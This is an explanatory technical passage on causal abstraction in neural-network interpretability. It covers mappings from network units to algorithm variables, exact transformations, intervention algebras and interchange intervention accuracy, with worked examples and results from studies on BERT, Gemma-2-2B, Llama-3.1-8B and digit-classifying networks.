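The equality network also has a mapping that fits every ordinary run and is still wrong. This mapping uses K₃ as the cell for B₁ and K₄ as the cell for B₂, translates 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 in both, and leaves out the other six hidden units. On all 16 inputs, K₃ equals H₁ + H₂ and K₄ equals H₃ + H₄, so the translated state of the network exactly matches the circuit's state. A researcher who only recorded activations would have no reason to prefer the original mapping.

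If we run the network on (1,0,0,0) and set K₃ to 0, its value when the first pair matches, the second hidden layer becomes (1,0,0,0). This makes Y = 1, so the network still answers "no", whereas the circuit with B₁ held at 1 answers "yes". Changing K₃ did not change K₁, which also depends on whether the first pair differs and gets this information directly from the first hidden layer. K₃ therefore carries the same information as B₁ but does not play the same part in the calculation. In the circuit, the first pair affects C only through B₁, but in the network it can also affect the output through K₁.

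### Marginalization, variable merge and value merge

Geiger and colleagues show that every mapping of this kind breaks down into three operations:

- Marginalization removes the forgotten variables and connects what came before them directly to what comes after.
- Variable merge bundles the variables in each cell into a single variable, whose value is the whole list of their values.
- Value merge treats different values of a variable as one.

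The proof is almost immediate, because a mapping already lists the forgotten variables, the cells and the functions that these operations need.

Their example is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. Call the inputs P and Q. Three hidden units and an output M follow:

- D₁ = ReLU(P − Q)
- D₂ = ReLU(Q − P)
- S = ReLU(P + Q)
- M = ½(D₁ + D₂ + S)

At most one of D₁ and D₂ is positive, and their sum is the gap between P and Q. Adding the gap to P + Q gives twice the larger number, which the output unit halves. For the input (5,2), D₁ = 3, D₂ = 0 and S = 7, so M = 5.

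Marginalization removes S, so the output takes P and Q directly, and M = ½(D₁ + D₂ + P + Q). Variable merge combines D₁ and D₂ into one variable, D, whose value on (5,2) is the pair (3,0). Finally, value merge reduces each pair to one bit, which is 1 if D₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints this test as "zero or more", but a ReLU unit's output is never negative, so the inequality must be strict.) The result is a readable algorithm that checks whether P is larger than Q, then returns P if it is and Q if it isn't.

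The result fails the commuting condition, although Geiger and colleagues offer it as a constructive abstraction of the network. When the network runs on (1,2) with D₁ and D₂ held at (3,0), the values they take on (5,2), it outputs ½(3 + 0 + 3) = 3, which is neither of its inputs. The same intervention sets the algorithm's bit to 1, so the algorithm returns P, which is 1.

The value merge causes the mismatch because it discards the size of the gap, which the output depends on. Until then, the model matches the network, and after the variable merge it still computes ½(3 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 3. Beckers and Halpern warn against this kind of merge in their introduction, writing that several variables should not be replaced by their sum if settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, retells a well-known case from medicine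 in which experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol both increased and decreased the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines HDL and LDL, which affect the risk differently, so its effect depends on which of them an experiment changes.

A value merge that discards less information fixes the example. If we replace the pair (D₁, D₂) with its sum D, then D is the gap between P and Q, and the algorithm returns ½(D + P + Q). Setting the pair to (3,0) now corresponds to setting the gap to 3, and both models output 3 on the input (1,2). They agree for any other pair as well, because the network's output depends on D₁ and D₂ only through their sum. So the network finds the maximum by adding half the gap to the average of the two numbers, rather than by comparing them and picking one. The two algorithms give the same output on every input, so we need an intervention to tell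 which one the network carries out.

A value merge can also remove irrelevant detail. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Merging all shades of red into one value gives a better explanation. Merging (1,0) and (0,1) in the equality network improves the explanation in the same way. The two pairs of activations record which of two different objects had the larger value, and this doesn't affect anything downstream.

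### From room temperatures to neural networks

Replacing many variables with a few is a much older idea than this definition. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out the mathematics for one kind of system in 1961. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, explain it with Simon's example of heat in a building. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into offices. The offices within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. A model of only the slow changes can therefore use one temperature per room, assuming that its offices are always equally warm. This approximation works because the variables in a group affect one another strongly and other groups only weakly.

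Yumi Iwasaki and Simon applied this thinking to causal models in a 1994 paper, *Causality and Model Abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues name as an early source for constructive abstraction. But the cells of the equality network are grouped on a different basis from strong interaction. H₁ and H₂ belong in one cell because the later layers respond only to their sum, even though neither affects the other.

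Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona came closer to this in papers from 2015 and 2016, which grouped detailed states by their effects. For example, two images count as the same if they have the same effect on the person or system classifying them. The researchers later used the method on weather data.

Beckers and Halpern then gave the general definition. They started from a looser relation between causal models that Paul Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed in 2017. They found that it allowed unrelated models to count as abstractions of each other, so they tightened it in several steps. Constructive abstraction is the last and strictest of these, and they expected it to be the most useful in practice. They conjectured that strong abstraction, the step before it, is equivalent to it apart from a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*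 (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, because their high-level variables don't correspond to separate groups of low-level ones.

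## Exact transformations and the choice of interventions

Two causal models can agree about the effects of interventions even if the variables of one have not been grouped into cells that match the variables of the other. For example, one model of a gas might track every molecule, while another has only temperature and pressure. An engineer who heats the gas expects both models to predict the same pressure. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced exact transformations in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* to define this kind of agreement. Their definition keeps the commuting condition but does not require the cells. It also lets researchers choose which interventions the models must agree about, and this choice can determine whether a high-level model satisfies the definition.

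### Two maps and two sets of interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and a window. A person can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch or cover the window. The allowed interventions are removing the first bulb, the second, or both, and the empty intervention, which changes nothing. Background factors such as daylight vary at random, so each intervention produces a probability distribution over the room's states.

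Now take a low-level and a high-level model, each with its own set of allowed interventions, and a function τ from low-level states to high-level states. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if there is a map ω from the low-level set to the high-level set such that, for every allowed low-level intervention i:

distribution of τ(low-level state) under i = distribution of the high-level state under ω(i)

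ω must be surjective, meaning that every allowed high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the high-level model would make predictions about actions that nobody could carry out.

ω must also preserve order. One intervention comes before another if the later one sets all the same variables to the same values and possibly sets others too. Removing the first bulb, for example, comes before removing both.

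Rubenstein and colleagues show why order matters with a model in which X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies at random, and X₃ is their sum plus noise. The high-level model keeps only the total X₁ + X₂ and X₃. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the total 1, and setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 makes it 0. If we translate these interventions as "set the total to 1" and "set the total to 0", all the distributions match. But a researcher who has set X₂ to 0 can reach the second low-level intervention by also setting X₁ to 0. In the high-level model, the researcher would have to undo the first intervention to make the second, because the total can't be set to both 1 and 0.

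### Total cholesterol

Rubenstein and colleagues use the conflicting trials of total cholesterol to show what can go wrong without an exact transformation. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a person's risk is 2 × LDL − HDL. A total of 200 made up of 150 LDL and 50 HDL gives a risk of 300 − 50 = 250, while the same total made up of 100 LDL and 100 HDL gives a risk of 200 − 100 = 100. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no definite effect on risk, and no model in which the total alone determines the risk can be right in both cases.

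A smaller set of interventions removes the conflict. Suppose we allow only diets that keep LDL and HDL in a ratio of 3:1. LDL is then 0.75 of the total and HDL is 0.25, so the risk is 1.5 × total − 0.25 × total = 1.25 × total. For these diets, the total does have a definite effect. Other ratios give other laws:

| Ratio of LDL to HDL in the allowed diets | Risk (fictitious) |
|---|---|
| 3:1 | 1.25 × total |
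| 1:1 | 0.5 × total |
| 1:3 | −0.25 × total |

In the last row, raising total cholesterol lowers the risk. Two research teams using different diets could each find a consistent law and still disagree about whether cholesterol is harmful.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a theorem about when averaging is safe. Suppose that n causes determine m effects through weighted sums, and that the weights leading out of each cause add up to the same number a. The average effect is then an/m times the average cause, plus noise, whatever the individual values of the causes. (Their printed theorem gives the factor as a/m, which is right for the sum of the causes, and Beckers and Halpern's version gives the right one for the average.) LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because their weights are 2 and −1.

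Even when the condition holds, a researcher has to set all the causes at once. Setting only one would leave their average free to vary with the others, whereas an intervention on the average fixes its value. Rubenstein and colleagues note that none of their examples would remain exact if they allowed a larger set of interventions.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern tightened exact transformation because a suitable choice of distributions or of ω can hide important differences between models. Each of their four stricter relations adds something to the one before:

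| Relation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The models agree about the allowed interventions, for one chosen pair of distributions |
| Uniform transformation | For every low-level distribution, some high-level distribution makes the models agree |
| Abstraction | τ determines ω, and every high-level state is the translation of some low-level state |
| Strong abstraction | Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, and the models agree about every low-level intervention that has a translation |
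| Constructive abstraction | τ works cell by cell |

Their first example shows that, with a suitable choice of distributions, any two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Suppose one model is of a roundworm and the other is of the equality circuit, only the empty intervention is allowed, and the background is fixed so that each model has only one state it can end up in. If τ maps every state of the worm to the circuit's one actual state, the circuit is an exact transformation of the worm. A similar map in the other direction makes the worm an exact transformation of the circuit. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that τ can also swap equally probable values, even if the swap makes no causal sense.

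Uniform transformation is meant to prevent this. If we allow the empty intervention alongside the 3:1 diets, the law "risk = 1.25 × total" is exact when everyone in the population already has a ratio of 3:1, but it is not uniform, because it fails for other populations. Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models passes the uniform test by their own definition, although they say it fails. A τ that maps every low-level state to the same high-level state gives the same result for every low-level distribution. The next relation, abstraction, excludes the pair because it requires τ to reach every high-level state.

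Another example shows what can go wrong when researchers are free to choose ω. Two models each have two binary variables, a switch and a lamp. In the wired model, the switch controls the lamp. In the unwired model, neither affects the other. The only allowed interventions in the wired model are turning the switch on or off, and the only ones in the unwired model are turning the switch and the lamp on together or off together. τ leaves every state as it is, and ω translates turning the switch on as turning both on, and likewise for off. Each intervention then produces the same state as its translation, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

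The same trick would also work for total cholesterol. We could translate the diet with 150 LDL and 50 HDL as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 250". If we translated every diet this way, the two models would agree about all of them, no matter what law connected the total to the risk in the high-level model, because the translated intervention overrides that law.

Abstraction rules out both cases by deriving ω from τ, using the rule that Beckers and Halpern applied to the voters. Turning the switch on must then translate into only turning the switch on, which doesn't affect the lamp in the unwired model. The diet must translate into setting only the total, so the law still determines the risk. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also avoids a freely chosen ω, by using one map to translate both states and interventions.

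Strong abstraction removes most of the remaining freedom to choose interventions, and this can be too strict. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object with a velocity, a height and a mass. The high-level model has only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If we set only the mass, both energies could still take any value, so the rule for translating interventions treats this as no intervention. But doubling the mass doubles both energies. The high-level model is still a useful abstraction if we allow only interventions that set all three variables together.

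The forgotten variables of the equality network behave like the mass. On the input (1,0,0,0), setting K₁ to 0 changes Y from 0.01 to 0 and the answer from "no" to "yes". The circuit has no variable for K₁, so the rule translates this intervention as doing nothing, and the circuit still answers "no". If the two models had to give the same answer under every intervention with a translation, the equality circuit would fail as an abstraction of a network that researchers built by hand to match it. It passes because Geiger and colleagues allow only interventions on cells. A theorem by Rubenstein and colleagues supports leaving such variables out of the high-level model. In a model without loops, removing variables that no allowed intervention sets always gives an exact transformation.

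### Intervention algebras

All the interventions so far hold variables at fixed values. In trained networks, researchers often want to change a quantity that is spread over many neurons, without fixing any single neuron. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend exact transformations to what they call interventionals, operations that take the functions of a model and return new ones. An interventional could turn a gate that tests for equality into an AND gate, or add something to a function while keeping the rest of it. But it could also replace the entire network with a different one, so Geiger and colleagues need a way to pick out the operations that act like setting a variable.

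They use two laws that hard interventions obey:

- If two interventions target different variables, their order doesn't matter.
- If two interventions target the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one.

A set of operations is an intervention algebra if its members combine exactly as the hard interventions on some set of variables do. Those variables need not be the ones the researcher first used to describe the model. For example, a model might have a single variable that holds a whole number, but operations that set individual digits of that number still combine as if each digit were a separate variable. If we set the tens digit of 472 to 0 and the units digit to 9, we get 409 in either order. If we set the tens digit to 5 and then to 8, the result is the same as if we had only set it to 8.

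Flipping a binary variable to the opposite of its usual value breaks the second law, because two flips restore the original function, whereas setting a variable to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once. A flip doesn't put the variable into a particular state, so it can't be the counterpart of "set B₁ to 1".

These laws matter because researchers combine interventions. In the equality circuit, setting B₁ and then B₂ gives the same result as setting them in the opposite order. If the order of the corresponding operations on a network mattered, at least one of them would be disturbing the other's target, and the network would not have separate counterparts of B₁ and B₂. The laws also yield Rubenstein and colleagues' ordering of interventions, in which one intervention comes before a second if performing it after the second changes nothing.

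An intervention algebra doesn't guarantee a good choice of interventions, however. The 3:1 diets form one because each new diet replaces the last, and they behave exactly like interventions on a single variable, the total. The laws show that the chosen operations combine as interventions do, but a researcher may have left out the operations that would cause trouble.

### Interventions as queries

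Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat the choice of interventions as a choice of questions. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. In their account, a causal model answers various kinds of queries, and an abstraction matches the queries of a high-level model with those of a low-level model. For each matched pair, translating the inputs and then answering the high-level query must give the same result as answering the low-level query and then translating its output. Different kinds of queries lead to different relations:

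| Kind of query | Relation between the models |
|---|---|
| What happens if we set these variables to any values we like? | constructive abstraction |
| What happens if we set them to values from runs on other inputs? | interchange abstraction |
| What happens under several different interventions, given the same background? | counterfactual abstraction |

Interchange interventions are therefore one of several classes of queries. They are hard interventions that use only values the low-level model produces itself, so interchange abstraction is weaker than constructive abstraction. For example, if the activations of the equality network can be any number, the network passes the test for interchange abstraction but fails the one for constructive abstraction, because no translation works for H₁ = 200.

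Exact transformations start from low-level interventions and use ω to find their high-level counterparts, but Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction is more basically a map from high to low. It maps the question of what happens if we set any given high-level variables, with the values left open, to the same question about their cells. Questions about setting only part of a cell, or a forgotten variable, then cause no difficulty, because no high-level question maps to them.

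### What a claim of abstraction has to state

To claim that the equality circuit is an abstraction of this network, we must also specify which interventions are allowed. The earlier mapping, which uses K₃ for B₁ and K₄ for B₂, gives an exact transformation if the 16 inputs are the only allowed interventions, because the translated states match the circuit's on every input. Deriving ω from τ doesn't rule out this mapping, since ω only maps each input to the circuit's corresponding input. The mapping fails if we also allow K₃ to be set to 0.

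The original mapping, which uses the first hidden layer, holds under all 256 interventions on the inputs and the two hidden cells, but it fails if we allow K₁ to be set to 0. Requiring agreement on every intervention that has a translation would therefore exclude both mappings, and requiring it only for interventions on the inputs would accept both. To separate them, a researcher has to choose a requirement between these two and state it. A complete claim of abstraction gives τ, ω (or the rule that determines ω), and the sets of interventions that the claim covers.

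It should also give a reason for leaving interventions out. In medicine, the reason may be practical, since no diet can set LDL and HDL to whatever values a doctor chooses. In a neural network, a programmer can set any activation to any value, so the reason has to come from the claim itself. The circuit doesn't specify how the network gets from B₁ and B₂ to C, which is a reason to leave out interventions on the second hidden layer. No similar reason supports allowing only interventions on the inputs, because the circuit does specify what happens when B₁ changes and the inputs stay the same.

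## Interchange interventions and their accuracy

To test an algorithm against a trained network, researchers often use interchange interventions, which insert only values from other runs of the same network. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### The procedure

To test whether a cell plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables, a researcher takes these steps:

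1. Patch the cell: run the network on the base input with the cell's values taken from the source input, and read the output.
2. Do the same in the algorithm: record the variable's value on the source input, hold the variable at that value during a run on the base input, and read the output.
3. Compare the two outputs.

For example, take the cell for B₂, H₃ and H₄, with base input (1,0,1,1) and source input (0,0,0,1). Each input has exactly one pair whose two values differ, so the network answers "no" to both. On the source input, the cell holds (0,1). Writing these values into the base run makes the first hidden layer (1,0,0,1) and the second (0,0,1,1), so Y = 0 and the answer becomes "yes". In the circuit, B₂ is 0 on the source input, and holding it at 0 in the base run gives C = same(0,0) = 1, which is also "yes". Neither original run gave this answer, so the swap did not just copy the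 source's answer.

Geiger and colleagues show that the researcher only needs to choose the cells and specify how the inputs correspond. The functions for the other cells follow from ordinary runs, because the values a cell takes on an input must translate into the value the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. Sometimes no such function exists. Suppose we use H₁ alone as the cell for B₁. H₁ is 0 on both (0,0,0,0), where the first pair matches, and (0,1,0,0), where the first pair differs. The value 0 would need two translations, so this mapping cannot be an abstraction.

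The example above is a single-source intervention. A multi-source intervention overwrites several non-overlapping cells, each with values from its own source input. In a recursive intervention, the inserted value comes from a run that already contained an interchange intervention. For instance, we run the equality network on (0,0,0,0) with the first cell taken from (1,0,0,0), and record only K₁, which is 1. Inserting this value into a normal run on (0,0,0,0) gives Y = 1, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". If we record and insert K₃ instead, the answer stays "yes". In this example, the change in the first pair therefore affects the answer through K₁. Researchers call this method path patching. A plain run on (1,0,0,0) would have supplied the same K₁, but in a larger network the intermediate run may reach a state that no single input produces.

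### Counting the tests

Geiger and colleagues define IIA as an expected value. Let P(i) be the probability of choosing intervention i, and let match(i) be 1 if the network's translated output under i equals the algorithm's output under ω(i), and 0 otherwise. Then:

IIA = sum over all i of P(i) × match(i)

If all the interventions are equally likely, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share that match. IIA compares only outputs, whereas the commuting condition compares complete states.

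If the base and source inputs are the same, the swap overwrites the cell with the values it already has, so nothing changes. IIA is then the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For an algorithm that always solves the task, that share is the network's ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab researchers note that a network can have perfect task accuracy and still have imperfect IIA. They also describe training networks for both by rewarding them for giving the algorithm's answer after swaps and the right answer on normal inputs.

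The equality network has only 16 inputs, so the full set of tests contains 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source for each intermediate variable, and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 triples when both cells get new values from separate sources. Many of these tests repeat one another because a cell takes only three different pairs of values.

| Test | Combinations of inputs | Different interventions |
|---|---|---|
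| No swap | 16 | 16 |
| Swap the cell for B₁ | 256 | 48 |
| Swap the cell for B₂ | 256 | 48 |
| Swap both cells | 4,096 | 144 |
| Total | 4,624 | 256 |

The 256 different interventions are the ones that the earlier proof covered. The network passes them all, so its IIA is 100%.

The rival mapping, which uses K₃ for B₁, does worse. When we swap K₃, the network and the circuit agree on only 160 of the 256 pairs, an IIA of 62.5%. Even this score overstates how well K₃ matches B₁, because in half of the pairs B₁ has the same value on both inputs and the swap should change nothing. The network and the circuit agree on all 128 of those pairs, but on only 32 of the 128 in which B₁ changes. In one experiment in *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair. They call it sensitivity on pairs that change the variable and invariance on pairs that leave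 it fixed. For K₃, sensitivity is 25% and invariance is 100%.

### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Interchange interventions avoid abnormal values such as H₁ = 200, but they can combine normal values in ways that no input does.

This causes no trouble for the correct mapping of the equality network, because the two pairs of objects vary independently, so any values we put into the two cells of the first hidden layer also occur together on some input. Swapping K₃ can cause trouble. The earlier test set K₃ to 0 on the input (1,0,0,0), which put the second hidden layer into a state that none of the 16 inputs produces, and Y rose to a hundred times its highest normal value.

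Some strange combinations of states are unavoidable. K₁ and K₃ both depend on whether the first pair differs, and an experimenter has to change one without the other to find out which of them the answer depends on. But training shapes how a network responds to states that arise from real inputs, so its response to a strange combination may be a poor guide to how it normally works. IIA counts a wrong answer after a swap as a failure whether the mapping is wrong or the swap put the network into a state that it handles badly.

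### BERT and natural-language inference

In 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* reported a large test of this kind on BERT, a language model from Google. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences, such as "every silly professor sells not every book", came from templates full of quantifiers and negations. After further training on the task, BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%.

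The researchers based their hypotheses about what BERT might be doing on the algorithm that labelled the dataset. That algorithm compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and then combines those into a relation between the whole sentences. The researchers derived 13 simpler algorithms from it, each with one intermediate variable. One variable was the relation between the objects of the two sentences, as when "odd idea" in the first is more specific than "idea" in the second. An interchange intervention replaces this relation with the one from another example and leaves the rest of the base example unchanged.

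BERT has 12 layers, each with a row of activations for every word or other token in the text. For each variable, the researchers tried dozens of these locations as the cell. They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran the intervention on all one million ordered pairs at each location.

They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members, in either direction, gave the algorithm's answer. At least one of these swaps also had to change that answer. They did not score the results by IIA, which Geiger and other colleagues proposed the following year. The table gives the size of the largest set found for some of the variables.

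| Relation between the two sentences' ... | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| verb phrases | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The best result, 383 examples out of 1,000, came from the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the relation from the activations. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, while the swaps worked at only a few.

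The score is strict because a single failed swap between two examples means they can't both be in the set. It is also lenient, since the researchers picked the set after seeing the results and required only one swap that changed the algorithm's answer. The other 617 examples remain unexplained. To check their choice of variable, the researchers tried 22 close variants, which added a word to the comparison or left out one or two. All of them did worse, but the best reached 37.2%, and a lead of 11 examples in 1,000 is a weak reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

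### A benchmark for finding cells

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) uses IIA to compare methods of finding cells. In one of its tasks, a language model reads a fact such as "The sky is blue", a question about the colour, and four lettered options. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct colour in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. Position and letter are separate variables, and the benchmark includes pairs of prompts that change either or both.

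Chang and colleagues ran this task on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They compared their method, PLOT, with several others, including distributed alignment search, which looks for combinations of neurons instead of single ones. PLOT matches variables to cells by how swapping them affects the output. The table shows some of their average results over five runs.

| Search method | IIA, position | IIA, letter | Minutes |
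|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, all layers | 92.2% | 87.0% | 510 |
| Distributed alignment search, layers chosen by PLOT | 88.1% | 86.9% | 25 |
| PLOT in two stages, combinations of neurons | 76.4% | 95.8% | 68 |
| PLOT in one stage, blocks of neurons | 42.9% | 76.2% | 113 |

In the one run for which they list locations, all four methods place the letter mostly in later layers than the position, as expected if the model finds the position first. But the scores vary widely even though the model and the algorithm stay the same. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues used a small network that adds four-bit numbers without errors. Its average IIA for the carried digits ranged from 76.7% to 99.1%, depending on the search method. A low IIA is therefore evidence against a particular mapping, but the algorithm may still be right.

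Chang and colleagues warn that a high IIA supports a mapping on the pairs they tested but does not by itself establish a constructive abstraction. Their swaps change one variable at a time and cover only a sample of the possible pairs.

### How Llama adds months

IIA can also show where a model combines two pieces of information. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" In one kind of swap, the source prompt asks for six months after October and the base prompt asks for two months after April. If the cell holds the starting month, the model should answer "December", two months after October.

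They looked for cells at the last position in the prompt, layer by layer. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was above 95% for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%. The results for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums were similar. The model seems to combine the two inputs in this block.

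But these scores don't show how the model combines the starting month and the number of months. The model represents months in a circle, so it might count around the circle from August to February. Or it might add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. Swapping the starting month, number of months or answer can't distinguish these algorithms because both have those variables, whereas only the second has a variable with the value 14.

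Feucht and colleagues tested for this variable by swapping values between tasks. They recorded the cell's values while the model answered a question about months and inserted them into a prompt with an ordinary sum. The model gave the expected total, such as 14 for six months after August, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. When the answer to the original question was September, the model gave 9 or 21, depending on the total before conversion. In the other direction, inserting values from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

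The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When it answered a month question incorrectly, the swap still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases, so many of the errors seem to happen when the model converts the total into a month. These success rates leave much unexplained, but counting around a circle of 12 would not explain why the number 14 appears at all.

### An audit of 50 image networks

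The choice of inputs also limits what a test can find. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built 50 networks to study this problem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink. A digit is large if it is at least 5, and small otherwise. The network should classify the second digit as large or small if the first is small, and the third digit if the first is large.

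In each network, a separate part reads each digit and produces a single bit. The intended algorithm treats this bit as the digit's size, but the bit could also depend on the ink color, or on both. The auditor saw 5,000 images in which large digits were always red and small ones always green, so the auditor could not tell these possibilities apart. Four rules for each of the three bits fit these images, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate algorithms.

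Khanzadeh and colleagues then changed one or two things in an image by recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size. They did this for 50 images per network and checked how often the intended algorithm predicted the wrong answer.

| Networks | Number | Accuracy on images like those observed | Edits the intended algorithm gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink always matched size in training | 5 | 100.0% | 52% |
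| Ink matched size 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | 6% |
| Ink matched size 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | 1% |
| Trained to follow randomly assigned rules | 20 | 99.0% | 33% |
| Output bypasses the first digit's bit | 10 | 100.0% | 52% |

The first five networks had learned to rely on the ink. Their accuracy did not reveal this, and the networks that the intended algorithm describes best were slightly less accurate. More images of the same kind would not have helped. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that for any algorithm an auditor chooses based on such images, some network that fits the same observations will contradict it on at least 36% of these edits.

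Swapping bits between the observed images would not have revealed the error in the first five networks either. On those images, a bit is 1 exactly when the digit is both large and red, so replacing it with a bit from another such image has the same effect whether it stands for size or for ink. The intended algorithm would therefore have an IIA of about 100%. The test can detect the error only if ink and size don't match in some of the base or source images.

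The ten bypass networks have the opposite problem. Their bit for the first digit correctly encodes the digit's size, but the output doesn't depend on this bit. It depends instead on a second reader, which responds to ink. Image edits show only that the network's answers depend on the first digit's ink. An interchange intervention on the bit reveals the bypass, because changing the bit has no effect, whereas under all 64 candidates the change would switch the network from one digit to the other.

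Khanzadeh and colleagues also designed a method for choosing interventions. It tests an intervention for which the remaining candidate algorithms give different predictions, discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong, and stops when the rest give the same predictions for every allowed intervention. When the true algorithm was among the candidates, this always led to correct predictions, and it needed at most six tests for up to two image edits. On the bypass networks, however, it led to incorrect predictions in every run that allowed two changes, including changes to bits. All the candidates were wrong about the first digit's bit in the same way, so there was no difference in their predictions to prompt a test of it. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions exposed 93% of these errors.

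## How approximate abstraction is scored

The commuting condition either holds or fails, and for most trained networks it fails under at least some interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) replaces this verdict with a number, but it is only one of many possible scores. Geiger and colleagues give a general form, in which a researcher makes three choices:

- a function, Sim, that compares two states of the high-level model and returns a number
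- a probability distribution, P, over the interventions
- a statistic, such as the mean, that combines the results into one score

If the statistic is the mean, the score is:

score = sum over all i of P(i) × Sim(τ(Network(i)), Algorithm(ω(i)))

Sim compares the two sides of the commuting condition. It can measure similarity, where higher is better, or distance, where lower is better. For IIA, Sim is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise.

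### Adding rounded numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the general form with a low-level model that adds two whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the low-level model outputs 37, which τ rounds down to 30, and the high-level model also outputs 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the low-level model outputs 42, which τ rounds down to 40, but the high-level model still outputs 30.

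Sim is the difference between the two sums, and the interventions set the two numbers so that all combinations of last digits are equally likely. The models disagree only when the last digits add up to ten or more, and then they differ by exactly 10. A last digit of 0 never causes a carry, 1 does so only with 9, 2 with 8 or 9, and so on, which makes 0 + 1 + ... + 9 = 45 of the 100 combinations. The expected error is therefore 10 × 0.45 = 4.5. (The paper writes the rounding as %10, which normally means the remainder after division by ten. That reading also gives 4.5.)

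The score depends on τ as well as on the models. If we round to the nearest ten instead, only 25 of the 100 combinations produce an error, and the expected error falls to 2.5.

### The worst case

An engineer can't use a mean of 4.5 to determine how large an error to prepare for. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest distance that any allowed intervention produces under any background conditions, which is 10 for the rounded sums. A high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if this largest distance is at most α, so exact abstraction is the case where α = 0. The paper leaves the choice of distance to the researcher, because people who use the same data may care about different variables. For example, someone who doesn't care about predicting height can give errors about height a weight of zero.

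The maximum distance is less useful as a score when a network's only outputs are "yes" and "no". The distance between two outputs is then either 0 or 1, so a mapping that fails one test out of 256 gets the same score as one that fails them all.

When background conditions vary at random, Beckers and colleagues average the error over them and take the maximum only over interventions. We can apply this to the rival mapping of the equality network, which uses K₃ for B₁, by treating the base input as the background. Setting K₃ to 0 gives the wrong answer on 8 of the 16 base inputs, and setting it to 1 gives the wrong answer on 4. The worse intervention has an error rate of 50%, while the average over both is 37.5%, which is 100% minus the 62.5% IIA reported earlier.

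They also doubt that every low-level intervention should count equally. The ideal gas law is meant for gases in equilibrium, and nobody who sets a room to 70°F means to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. So they let the researcher assign a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention, and they average over these ways before taking the maximum.

### Errors that add up

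Researchers often simplify a model in stages. They might first prune a network and then describe the pruned network with an algorithm. If both steps have small errors, they hope the algorithm is also close to the original network.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that this can fail. Their example is a model of two air conditioners and the temperature of a room, simplified in two steps that each remove one air conditioner's effect on the temperature. With both machines at their highest setting, they measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the error between the first model and the last is 1.52. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, and the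 final one in about 1% (the paper prints 0.01%, apparently a slip). They also construct cases in which the error of each step is arbitrarily small but the overall error is arbitrarily large.

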